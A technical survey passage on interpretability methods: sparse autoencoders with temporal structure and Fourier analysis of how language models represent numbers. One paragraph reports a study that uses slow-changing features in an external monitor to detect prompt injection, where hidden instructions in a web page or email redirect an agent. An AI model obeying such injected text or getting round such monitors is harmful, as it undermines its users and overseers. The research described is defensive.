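The first token can't explain the main results on Gemma and Llama. If every text begins with the same start marker, the activations at that position are identical and their intrinsic dimension is exactly 1, but this doesn't make the dimension keep rising over hundreds of later positions. The autocorrelation measurement compares the first token only with tokens within 20 places of it. The first token also adds only one direction to the span of 500 preceding activations.

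### The assumption built into a sparse autoencoder

An ordinary SAE processes each token separately. Lubana and colleagues argue that its training objective amounts to assuming that the tokens are independent and identically distributed. For a text of T tokens, the objective is to minimise

L = Σ ‖x(t) − D z(t)‖² + λ Σ R(z(t)),  summing over t = 1, …, T

Here x(t) is the activation at token t, z(t) is the list of feature strengths, and the columns of D are the dictionary directions. R is a penalty on using many features, such as the sum of the strengths, and λ sets its weight. Taking the exponential of −L turns the sums into products:

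exp(−L) = Π exp(−‖x(t) − D z(t)‖²) × Π exp(−λ R(z(t)))

Bayes' rule has the same form. The probability of the strengths given the activations is proportional to the probability of the activations given the strengths, times the prior probability of the strengths. The first product is the probability of the activations if the reconstruction errors are Gaussian noise. The second must then be the prior:

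P(z(1), …, z(T)) ∝ Π exp(−λ R(z(t)))

If a probability is a product of one factor per token, the tokens are independent. Because the factor is the same function for every token, they are also identically distributed, and so stationary. For example, the number of active features has the same distribution at token 10 as at token 400.

The argument extends to SAEs that limit the number of active features directly. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest strengths at every token. A BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of K per token over a batch, so it can keep more on some tokens than on others. Strictly, this shared limit makes the tokens dependent, since using more features on one leaves fewer for the rest. Lubana and colleagues recover independence by replacing the limit with a fixed penalty per active feature.

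An SAE can still fit correlated data, because its prior doesn't penalise correlation. If a feature is active with strength 1 on ten tokens, it adds 10λ to the objective whether the tokens are consecutive or scattered. So when two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well with equal penalties, the objective is the same for both, even if only one has features that stay active through a passage. The prior can therefore affect which features an SAE finds without making its reconstructions worse.

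Luo and colleagues measured how much a standard SAE loses by ignoring earlier tokens. They added feature strengths from an earlier token to each reconstruction, scaled by one learned weight per feature. At a lag of one token, this removed 0.6 to 0.9 per cent of the remaining error in Pythia-160M, a small open model, and about 0.4 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. Using feature strengths from unrelated text removed none of the error. Past features therefore contain information that the SAE misses, but this simple weighting captures very little of it.

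Lubana and colleagues also argue from geometry. Suppose the activations near some point form a smooth m-dimensional surface, and the SAE uses only K features at a time, with K < m. Any fixed set of K features can only produce a flat K-dimensional region, which can't cover the surface. An SAE with low error must therefore switch features between neighbouring points, so similar activations can get quite different descriptions. The proof is sound, but applying it requires knowing the dimension of the surface around a single activation. The intrinsic dimension they measured counts directions across many texts, and in the example of the 100 topics it is 100 even though one feature is always enough. Their measurements therefore don't establish that K < m.

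### Temporal Feature Analysis

As an alternative, Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part predicted from the context and a new part. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the current activation and all earlier ones into lists of feature strengths.
2. An attention layer compares the current list with the earlier ones and takes a weighted average of values computed from the earlier ones. The result is the predicted part, in which any number of features can be active.
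3. The method converts the predicted part back into an activation vector and subtracts it from the real one. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK SAE encodes what remains, and its few active features are the new part.
4. The sum of both parts gives the reconstruction. Training adjusts everything together to reduce the squared error, and only the new part has to be sparse.

The current activation helps determine which earlier tokens receive attention, so the "predicted" part is not a forecast in the usual sense. The method finds how the current activation resembles earlier ones, which is easier than predicting it from them alone.

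Lubana and colleagues trained the method and several standard SAEs on a billion activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the squared error relative to the size of the activations, followed by the share of variance explained.

| Test texts | BatchTopK SAE | Temporal Feature Analysis | Attention part trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.152; 72% | 0.139; 73% | 0.34; 29% |
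| Web text | 0.139; 79% | 0.139; 79% | 0.36; 40% |
| Code | 0.149; 75% | 0.152; 75% | 0.38; 33% |

The new method reconstructs activations about as well as a BatchTopK SAE, which supports the objection that a method can fit activations well even with an independent prior.

In the full method, the predicted part made up 74 to 81 per cent of the reconstruction, measured by vector length. Lubana and colleagues connect this with the 80 per cent of variance that lies in the span of the context, but length and variance are different measures. By itself, the predicted part explained only 11 to 17 per cent of the variance, while the new part explained 64 to 66 per cent. A long vector that hardly changes from token to token adds a lot of length but little variance, so much of the predicted part is probably a large component that many tokens share.

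The balance also depends on the layer. In a layer about 80 per cent of the way through Llama, the new part tended to dominate during training. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context that no longer helps predict the next token, and that ordinary SAEs may suit those layers better.

### Slow and fast halves of the spectrum

To find out which variation each method captures, Lubana and colleagues took the Fourier transform of Gemma's activations along stories of up to 100 tokens. They split the spectrum into slow and fast halves of equal energy, at about a tenth of the highest frequency, or a period of roughly 20 tokens. If the energy includes the zero-frequency component, part of the slow half is the mean activation over the story.

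They then compared each half with the feature strengths using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA tabulates the similarity between every pair of tokens in each representation, then measures how closely the two tables match. A score of 1 means the tables have the same pattern.

| | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | BatchTopK SAE | New part | Predicted part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow half | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
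| Fast half | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

The two parts separate clearly, but some of the separation comes from the method itself. The predicted part is an average over earlier tokens, and averages vary slowly. A running mean of the activations might also score highly on the slow half, so comparing against one would show what the attention layer adds.

The standard SAEs score 0.35 to 0.37, so they still reflect slow variation despite the independent prior. They resemble the fast half more, as the argument about priors predicts, but the unfiltered activations might too. Without scores for those activations, we can't tell how much of the difference the SAEs introduced. The results fit a mild bias towards fast variation better than a complete failure to represent slow variation.

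### Stories, garden paths and random walks

Lubana and colleagues next tested whether the predicted part follows events in a story. GPT-5 wrote 50 short stories with abrupt changes of scene and marked where each event began and ended. In the predicted part, tokens from the same event were much more similar to each other than tokens from different events. In standard SAEs and in the new part, similarity was generally low both within and between events.

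Tokens from the same event are also closer together on average, so any slowly varying signal would tend to pass this test. A fairer test would compare pairs of tokens the same distance apart, some within one event and some across a boundary. If the pairs across a boundary were still less similar, the predicted part would depend on events and not just on proximity.

The next test used garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" turns out to be a verb. GPT-5 wrote 50 such sentences and 50 versions without the ambiguity, such as "The sailors man the boat". Lubana and colleagues averaged the feature strengths over each of the subject, verb and object, then measured how similar the three averages were. In the predicted part, these similarities were almost the same for both kinds of sentence, while in standard SAEs they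 changed a lot. Lubana and colleagues conclude that the predicted part captures the correct grammatical structure.

That conclusion needs more support, because a representation that ignored grammar would also give the same similarities for both kinds of sentence. Gemma also processes text from left to right, so its activation at "man" can't reflect the later words that settle the reading. A more convincing test would be to train a probe on the object tokens and see whether it can predict which word the model treats as the verb.

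The strongest test changes the model's activations. Lubana and colleagues arranged nine words in a three-by-three grid and gave Gemma a 500-token random walk between neighbouring words. The model learned to predict the neighbours from this text alone. A two-dimensional plot of the predicted part showed the grid clearly, while standard SAEs recovered only some of it. Lubana and colleagues then used the predicted part to replace the last token's representation with that of another word, and the model's predictions changed as expected for four of the nine words. The same edit with standard SAEs had essentially no effect. This is evidence that the model uses the predicted part, though the task was artificial and the edit worked for fewer than half of the words.

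Temporal Feature Analysis still assumes that the new part is independent and identically distributed from token to token, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge may be false. In signal processing, the standard way to check a prediction is to test its errors for remaining autocorrelation. Here, that would mean measuring the autocorrelation of the new part at different lags and positions. The TopK version also gives every token the same number of new features, although a sentence that changes the subject presumably brings in more new information than one that continues it.

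### Temporal SAEs

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) leaves the SAE itself unchanged but trains it to favour features that change slowly. It reserves 20 per cent of the features for high-level content such as the topic, and leaves the other 80 per cent for details such as grammar. The high-level features reconstruct each activation as well as they can by themselves, and the rest fill in what is missing.

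An extra loss then encourages the high-level strengths at token t to resemble those at token t − 1 of the same text more than those from other texts in the batch. The comparison with other texts is important because giving every token the same strengths would satisfy a loss that only rewarded similarity. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced this contrastive loss with a plain penalty on differences between neighbours, probes became 7 percentage points less accurate at identifying the subject of an exam question and 10 points less accurate at identifying which question a token came from.

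The assumption is that high-level content stays the same throughout a text. This is stronger than stationarity, since a stationary signal can vary. But the loss compares only adjacent tokens, so the features can still change over a longer passage. When Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated passages, the most active features mostly switched at the boundaries.

Some features continued to fire in later, unrelated passages, which they take as a sign that the model retains earlier context. Since the encoder processes one activation at a time, the trigger must be present in the later activations. But if the feature responds to something broad, the trigger may have nothing to do with the earlier passage. Running the later passage alone would settle this, because a feature that reflects retained context should then not fire.

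Bhalla and colleagues measured smoothness by the largest jump in each feature's strength between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation, so lower scores mean smoother features. On Gemma-2-2B, the high-level features scored 0.10 and the others 0.15. All features together scored 0.13, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The new loss therefore separated smoother features from rougher ones without making the features smoother overall.

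### Persistent SAEs

Luo and colleagues let training decide how slow each feature should be. Each feature has a strength a(t) at the current token, as in a BatchTopK SAE, and a state h(t) that carries over from one token to the next:

h(t) = λ h(t − 1) + (1 − λ) a(t)

The model learns a separate λ between 0 and 0.999 for each feature, and the SAE reconstructs the activation from the states. When λ is 0, the state equals the current strength. When λ is 0.9, the state keeps 90 per cent of its previous value and adds 10 per cent of the current strength. This is a causal, linear low-pass filter, and it is time-invariant because λ is the same at every position. Persistent SAEs therefore don't assume that tokens are independent, but their filters don't adapt to position.

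Before building the model, Luo and colleagues checked whether the features of standard SAEs persist. They took the tokens where a feature was active and measured how strongly later activations still pointed in that feature's direction. As a control, they used documents made by joining sentences from different sources. This destroys only the continuity of the document, whereas shuffling single tokens would also destroy the structure within each sentence.

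Persistence fell roughly as lag^−0.32 in real documents and lag^−0.9 in shuffled ones. When the lag grows tenfold, about half of the persistence remains in real documents and about an eighth in shuffled ones. This difference shows that document-level context keeps feature directions elevated for a long time. It is evidence of long-range dependence, but a stationary signal could produce the same curves.

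The learned values of λ were mostly small. In Pythia-160M the median was about 0.13, so a typical feature keeps about 13 per cent of its state after one token. Only 5 per cent of features had a λ above roughly 0.45. Features decayed more slowly in larger models, with a median λ of 0.34 in Pythia-12B.

Persistent SAEs explained 73 per cent of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, the same as BatchTopK SAEs. But they had about 560 nonzero states at each token, compared with 20 nonzero strengths in the BatchTopK SAE. When Luo and colleagues limited both to their 20 largest values, the Persistent SAE explained 69 per cent and the BatchTopK SAE 72 per cent, so the memory didn't improve reconstruction at equal sparsity.

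Averaging makes the slow features smooth. On Gemma, the states of the slowest 1 per cent scored 0.03 for smoothness (lower is smoother), but their strengths before averaging scored 0.26, rougher than a BatchTopK SAE at 0.14. Luo and colleagues report both numbers and note that the smoothness results partly from the construction.

They also compared their model with simple running averages of a standard SAE's strengths, the kind of control the BERT band experiment lacked. They used linear probes to identify the subject of each part of a text made from exam questions in five subjects. The scores below are AUROCs on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over the subjects.

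| Representation | 1% of features | All features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.52 | 0.79 | 73% |
| The same with a running average, λ = 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 33% at best |
| Persistent SAE, slowest features first | 0.80 | 0.83 | 73% |

With all features available, the running average identified the subject better than the Persistent SAE did, so averaging alone is enough to identify it. The Persistent SAE's advantage is that it concentrates this information in a few features, finds them without subject labels, and still reconstructs the activations well.

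### Comparing the three methods

| | Temporal Feature Analysis | Temporal SAE | Persistent SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of other tokens | Attention over all earlier tokens | Training compares neighbours, but the encoder reads one token | Each feature averages its own past strengths |
| Remaining assumption | The new part is independent and identically distributed | High-level content stays constant | Each feature fades at the same rate everywhere |
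| Variance explained on Gemma-2-2B (BatchTopK SAE in the same study) | 73–79% (72–79%) | 75% (76%) | 73% (73%) |
| Main control | Attention part trained alone | Similarity penalty without contrast | Shuffled documents and running averages |

The percentages come from separate studies with different test texts, so we can't use them to rank the methods. But Luo and colleagues trained all three under similar conditions and found that Temporal Feature Analysis explained only 62 per cent of the variance on Gemma. Its attention layer also added about 1.07 billion parameters, while the Persistent SAE's values of λ added 16,384.

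That comparison may be unfair to Temporal Feature Analysis, which was trained on about 500 million tokens instead of a billion. Lubana and colleagues observed that the new part dominates at first and the predicted part takes over only after an unstable phase, so a shorter run could end before that happens. Training both methods until their errors stop falling would show whether the gap is real.

Luo and colleagues tested whether these features help detect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. They used Gemma-2-2B as an external monitor that read transcripts of another model's work. They trained a probe at the end of the untrusted text and tested whether it could still detect the injection up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and standard SAEs worked best at first but fell towards chance, while slow features kept a clearer signal.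 Adding the slow features' directions to the monitor's activations also had the largest effect on whether it reported an injection, so the monitor can at least respond to those directions.

The stored states probably explain little of this long memory. Among the slow Gemma features that Luo and colleagues give as examples, the highest λ is 0.918. A feature with that λ retains 1.4 per cent of its state after 50 tokens and almost none after 350. Retaining half of the state for 350 tokens would require a λ of about 0.998. Unless some features are that slow, the signal must come from Gemma's own activations, which repeatedly reactivate the same features. Luo and colleagues mention this as one of two possible sources. One could measure how much the stored states contribute by resetting them to zero at the end of the untrusted text and running the same probe.

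## Fourier analysis over input values: how networks represent numbers

When the signal is sampled over input values, each sample comes from a separate run of the network, so attention can't carry information between samples the way it does between tokens in a text. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (Bao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a whole sequence of numbers into one prompt and treats its tokens as a graph.

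### Adding on a circle

The founding case is a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained to add modulo 113, described in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Sums wrap round at 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17. The network receives a token for each number and an equals sign, and scores the 113 possible answers. Every number has its own embedding vector of 128 coordinates, and nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. The training set contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these, but needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could answer nearly all the other pairs. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

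Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the trained embeddings along the number axis. Only 6 of the 56 positive frequencies had appreciable energy, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles per 113 numbers. Their periods are about 8.1, 3.2, 2.8, 2.7 and 2.2 numbers.

For each frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embeddings provide the cosine and sine of wa and wb, which place each number at an angle on a circle. The attention and feed-forward blocks then combine them according to two identities from trigonometry:

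cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb) = sin(w(a + b))

The final matrices turn these values into a score for every candidate answer c:

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(w(a + b − c)),  summing over the five frequencies, with a weight αₖ for each

For a = 50, b = 80 and k = 14, the cosine and sine of wa are about 0.341 and 0.940, and those of wb are about 0.849 and −0.528. The first identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 ≈ 0.786, which is the cosine of 130w. It is also the cosine of 17w, because the extra 113 turns the angle through exactly 14 full circles, so wrapping 130 to 17 needs no separate step.

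One frequency isn't enough to identify the answer. The wave with k = 14 adds 1 to the score of 17, but it also adds 0.998 to the score of 25, because 25 is almost a full period away from 17. With equal weights, the five waves give 17 a total score of 5 and 25 a total of only about 1.4.

A quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variance in each neuron's activation for 433 of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward block. The five-wave formula explains 95 per cent of the variance in the answer scores.

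### Why waves suit modular addition

In addition modulo 113, increasing the input a by s also increases the correct answer by s. This property follows from the definition of modular addition, so it doesn't need to be measured. Shifting a number by s rotates the cosine-and-sine pair at each frequency w by the angle ws without mixing frequencies, so waves are natural coordinates for the task. Using one spectrum for every position in a text, however, assumes stationarity, which the measurements on Gemma and Llama contradict.

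This symmetry doesn't force a network to use waves, since memorising the pairs also works. It doesn't favour particular frequencies either. Because 113 is prime, we can multiply every number by the same factor from 1 to 112, wrapping round each time, and all the sums remain correct. This relabelling can turn any frequency into any other, so the five the network uses presumably depend on its random starting weights.

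### Deleting frequencies

To test whether the network uses these waves, Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the answer scores over all pairs of inputs, deleted chosen frequencies and inverted the transform. Deleting any of the five key frequencies raised the loss substantially, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. The second result is weak evidence, because the other frequencies had little energy. But deleting everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, which shows that the five frequencies are enough.

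They also intervened earlier, in the feed-forward block, where ten directions correspond to the sine and cosine of the five frequencies. Keeping only these directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

The same filters helped to explain grokking. During the first 1,400 passes, the network's performance on the training pairs did not depend on the key frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually came to depend on them, even though the network still failed on new pairs. Performance on new pairs jumped only afterwards, as the training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. Test scores alone would not have shown the gradual change before this jump. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same behaviour with other prime moduli and network depths.

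### Spikes in language models

Number embeddings in language models have spikes in their Fourier spectra, even though ordinary sums don't wrap round and so give no similar reason to expect waves. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found spikes at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and a single token for each number up to 520.

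*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in many more systems. These include the transformers GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3, recurrent language models such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector.

Decimal notation explains which periods appear. Any function of a number's last digit repeats every ten numbers, so apart from its mean, it can have energy only at periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. A spike at one of these periods shows that the embeddings are related to the last digit, but it doesn't show how they are related.

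How many numbers are sampled can also change the spectrum. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports a spike at period 2 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, with 360 numbers but not with 361. The transform of 361 samples has no wave with a period of exactly 2, so the energy spreads over neighbouring frequencies and the peak falls to about 64 per cent of its height. Using a multiple of ten samples avoids this for all the decimal periods.

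Spikes can also come from token frequencies alone. Fu and colleagues counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in their training text, and the Fourier spectrum of the counts had the same spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often. They then replaced every number in the text with a random draw from this distribution and trained a transformer on the result. The surrounding words now gave no information about which number appeared, but the transformer's number embeddings still had the spikes.

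An untrained embedding table usually consists of independent random values, whose expected spectrum is flat. Spikes in the spectrum therefore come from training, but a model can develop them just by learning which numbers are common.

### From spikes to last digits

Whether an embedding reveals a number's last digit is a question for a probe. Suppose we sort N number embeddings into T classes by their remainder on division by T. Fu and colleagues show that

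total power at period T and its harmonics = N × average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean

If this power is zero, all the class means are equal, and a probe trained by logistic regression can't beat chance, for the same reason that topic probes failed on BERT's higher frequency bands. Other linear rules can sometimes do better. For example, if one class has the values −1, −1 and 2 and the other has 1, 1 and −2, both means are zero, but a threshold at zero classifies four of the six values correctly.

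High power doesn't guarantee that a probe will succeed. The class means may be far apart while the members of each class are scattered so widely that the classes overlap. Fu and colleagues found this in an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. The LSTM's embeddings had more power at period 10 than a transformer's, but their best ratio of between-class to within-class variance was about a hundred times smaller.

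The table shows how well linear probes identified the last digit, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Every system had the spikes. Fu and colleagues trained all the systems on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, except where they altered the text as described.

| Source of the number embeddings | Score for last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 |
| Mamba-2 (recurrent) | 80.1 |
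| Gated DeltaNet (recurrent) | 77.8 |
| Transformer, at most 8 numbers per text | 77.2 |
| Transformer, 1 number per text | 45.0 |
| Transformer, texts cut into pairs of tokens | 40.6 |
| word2vec (fixed word vectors) | 29.3 |
| Transformer, numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Transformer, numbers drawn at random | about 0 |
| LSTM | about 0 |
| Counts of each number, no model | about 0 |

The scores fall as the training text contains less information about how numbers relate to words and to each other, while the spikes stay almost the same. Architecture also affects the scores. The LSTM's improved when Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let each layer add to its input, as in a transformer. Even the best embeddings gave scores near chance for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, so they don't support modular arithmetic in general.

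A model trained only on sums can also learn these features, depending on how it splits numbers into tokens. Zhou and colleagues found no spikes in a GPT-2-XL that they trained from scratch on addition and concluded that pretraining is crucial, but every number in their task was a single token. Fu and colleagues trained transformers on numbers of up to nine digits, split into groups of three. Each group in the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, apart from carries, so the task includes modular addition. These models developed clear spikes, and probes for remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect. With one token per number, the spectra varied between training runs and probe accuracy stayed near chance.

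Changing the number base changed the periods. Training on sums in base 15 gave perfect probes for periods 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes appeared at arbitrary frequencies and the probes failed. Fu and colleagues attribute this to 16 being a power of a single prime, which means the task can't be split into independent smaller ones. However, Nanda and colleagues' network also used arbitrary frequencies, so the base-16 models may still add numbers using circles that these probes can't detect.

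### Decoding the exact number

Predicting the number itself is harder, because each model has only one embedding for each number, and an ordinary classifier has no weights for a number missing from its training data. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a probe that learns to build the weights by combining a fixed set of sines and cosines. Evaluating these combinations at 42 gives the weights for 42, even if the probe has never seen that number's embedding.

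The probe was tested on numbers left out of its training, with all 1,000 numbers from 0 to 999 as possible answers. It was almost always right for most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, and did better than linear probes and a probe based on binary digits. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and when the embeddings were shuffled among the numbers. Shuffling is a good surrogate because it keeps every vector and destroys only the numerical order.

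The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings hardly resemble waves. The probe did poorly on it, yet the model got only 0.05 per cent of additions and 0.37 per cent of subtractions wrong. Either a model can add accurately without wave-like structure in its embeddings, or it builds that structure in later layers.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the method to activations throughout the network. Their probe learns the frequency, phase and size of each wave. Its accuracy was above 90 per cent in most layers of the six models tested, using numbers in ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking. The lowest scores came mainly from the first and last layers. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did not work on ordinary text. With a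 few examples, the method also decodes weekdays and months, which language models arrange in circles.

A probe trained on one middle layer usually works on the others too. Štefánik and colleagues attribute this mainly to the residual stream, so the probe's success across layers doesn't mean that each layer recomputes the number.

They also found that the 63 strongest frequencies of the number embeddings were the same in all eight models they compared. They chose 63 because it was the longest list with perfect agreement, so the exact figure means little. Agreement was weaker for the embeddings of other tokens, however. The results of Fu and colleagues suggest that the models agree partly because they learned from similar text, in which the same numbers are common.

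### Interventions on the waves

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260, then tested whether it uses waves to add. They read each block's output as scores for the possible answers and treated those scores as a signal over the answer's value. To filter out unwanted frequencies, they made the smallest change to the output that removed them from the scores. They classed frequencies with periods longer than about 10 as low. Without filtering, the model was right 99.7 per cent of the time.

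| Frequencies removed | From attention (%) | From feed-forward (%) | From both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| High | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

They conclude that the feed-forward blocks mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly determines its last digit. But the two roles overlap. Removing high frequencies from both kinds of block lowers accuracy far more than the two separate losses combined, so either can partly replace the other. An accuracy of 98.1 per cent also means about seven times as many errors as 99.7 per cent.

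The kinds of error are better evidence than the fall in accuracy, because any large disturbance could lower accuracy. Without low frequencies in the feed-forward blocks, answers were often wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but had the correct last digit. Without high frequencies in attention, answers were off by less than 6. General damage would be unlikely to leave one part of the answer intact each time.

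Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, represent a number as a generalised helix, meaning a straight line combined with circles. They fit the activation for each number a as a weighted sum of a itself and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T, for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

To test the fit, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the one the helix gives for the right number, and measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer. As baselines, they used a polynomial and the nine principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. The percentages give each method's largest effect at any layer of GPT-J as a share of the largest effect of inserting the complete activation.

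| Task | Helix (%) | Circles only (%) | Principal components (%) | Polynomial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86 | 82 | 74 | 37 |
| a − 23 | 95 | 88 | 83 | 39 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83 | 78 | 96 | 83 |
| a × 1.5 | 66 | 62 | 85 | 62 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68 | 65 | 71 | 44 |

The helix does best on addition and subtraction. More surprisingly, it misses about a third of the effect on the last task, where the model only has to repeat the number. GPT-J must therefore have information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

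The controls support the addition result. The helix still worked on numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark had left out of the fit, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. Removing the helix directions from an activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

The circle with period 100 is the least certain part. The fit covered only the numbers from 0 to 99, over which this wave completes a single cycle, so it could be approximating any smooth curve. Its sine is also correlated with the linear term. Extending the range would be difficult because the main direction of variation jumps at 100, where three-digit numbers begin. The input-value axis is therefore not uniform in GPT-J, unlike in modular addition.

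In a smaller experiment, Kadlčík and colleagues tried to correct addition mistakes in Llama 3 1B by adjusting the embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999, the only numbers their probe had misread. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent. This result is suggestive at best, because the experiment covered only four numbers and did not compare the adjustments with other changes of the same size.

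When a model was about to give a wrong answer, Štefánik and colleagues moved its activations towards the wave pattern of the correct one. This fixed up to 30 per cent of multiplication errors and up to 42 per cent of division errors, which shows that later layers respond to the pattern. The figures don't measure an improvement in the model's own arithmetic, because the researchers supplied the correct answer and reported results for the best intervention strength at each layer.

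### Competing accounts of addition

These results show that waves matter in several models, but they don't show exactly how the models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue for the Clock, the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for a and b to the last token. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into answer scores.

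Circles may help because they tolerate noise. Neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on a circle with period 10, but close together on a long line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along this line gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time for sums below 100. GPT-J itself was right more than 80 per cent of the time on these sums.

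Researchers have not yet observed the step that multiplies the waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses the trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate the calculation and note that Nanda and colleagues couldn't either. They also cite a rival algorithm, named the Pizza, that Zhong and colleagues found in some small transformers in 2023. It computes the answer using waves of half the frequency. Either algorithm could produce a spectrum with the same spikes.

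Zhou and colleagues argue that the model first estimates the answer and then refines it, which is largely compatible with the Clock. They based this partly on applying the model's final unembedding matrix to each layer's activations, which gave predictions that gradually approached the answer. Štefánik and colleagues dispute the gradual refinement because their probe recovers the result more accurately than such methods do.

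Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) pose a sharper challenge in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, arguing that language models combine many simple rules to do arithmetic instead of following one algorithm. Individual neurons respond to certain patterns or ranges and raise the scores of matching answers. For example, one neuron in layer 30 favours the tokens "5", "05" and "005", and they classify it as responding to results between 4 and 6.

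Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of model. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled GPT-J neurons with wave formulas, which gave about 75 per cent of the performance of the real neuron values. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for a + b had a weaker effect, and they think this model likely uses a modified algorithm. Models that split numbers into single digits, such as Gemma 2, also need a way to combine them.

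The two accounts also overlap. A neuron that responds to every result ending in 5 follows a simple rule, but its activation repeats every ten numbers, so it has the spectrum the Clock predicts. A neuron that responds only to results between 4 and 6, by contrast, has energy at many frequencies, which four periods can't reproduce. Measuring how much of each neuron's variation the four periods explain, in the same model and on the same sums, would show how much each kind of neuron contributes to the computation.

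## What linearity means here, and where it fails

Papers on activations use the word "linear" for three different claims. Linear analysis means that the researcher's tool is linear. For example, the DCT of a sum of two signals is the sum of their DCTs, and filters behave the same way. This holds whether or not the network is linear. Linear representation means that the network stores concepts as directions that add up, so subtracting one direction removes one concept without changing the others. The third claim is that the network, or part of it, is a linear time-invariant system. It would then have a transfer function, which scales each frequency and shifts its phase by fixed amounts, like an audio equaliser.

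| Method or conclusion | Needs linear representation? | Needs a linear system? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing a power spectrum or filtering activations | No | No |
| Training a linear probe on one frequency band | Only for the property it predicts | No |
| Describing activations with an SAE | Yes | No |
| Concluding that removing a band removed one kind of content | Yes | No, if the researcher runs the network and measures the effect |
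| Concluding that a layer passes slow waves and weakens fast ones in any text | No | Yes |

### New frequencies from nonlinear functions

A linear time-invariant system can't create new frequencies, but a feed-forward block can. A common nonlinear function in these blocks is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Applied to a cosine, it gives

ReLU(cos wt) = 1/π + (1/2)cos(wt) + (2/(3π))cos(2wt) − (2/(15π))cos(4wt) + …

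This follows from writing ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 term is the original wave at half its amplitude. The |x|/2 term repeats twice per cycle, so it contains only a constant and waves at even multiples of the original frequency (even harmonics). Half of the output's energy is at the original frequency, 41 per cent is in the constant and 9 per cent is in the wave at twice the original frequency.

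Kechris, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *DC is all you need*, derive the same kind of result for image-processing networks. *Full-Precision and Ternarised Neural Networks with Tunnel-Diode Activation Functions* (2025) reports a numerical check in which passing a 16 Hz sine wave through ReLU produces new peaks at 32, 64 and 96 Hz.

The formula holds only for a wave centred on zero. If a neuron's input also contains a positive constant larger than the wave's amplitude, ReLU changes nothing, and if it contains a negative constant that large, the output is zero. ReLU's effect on a wave therefore depends on what else is in the input, so no single multiplier can describe it.

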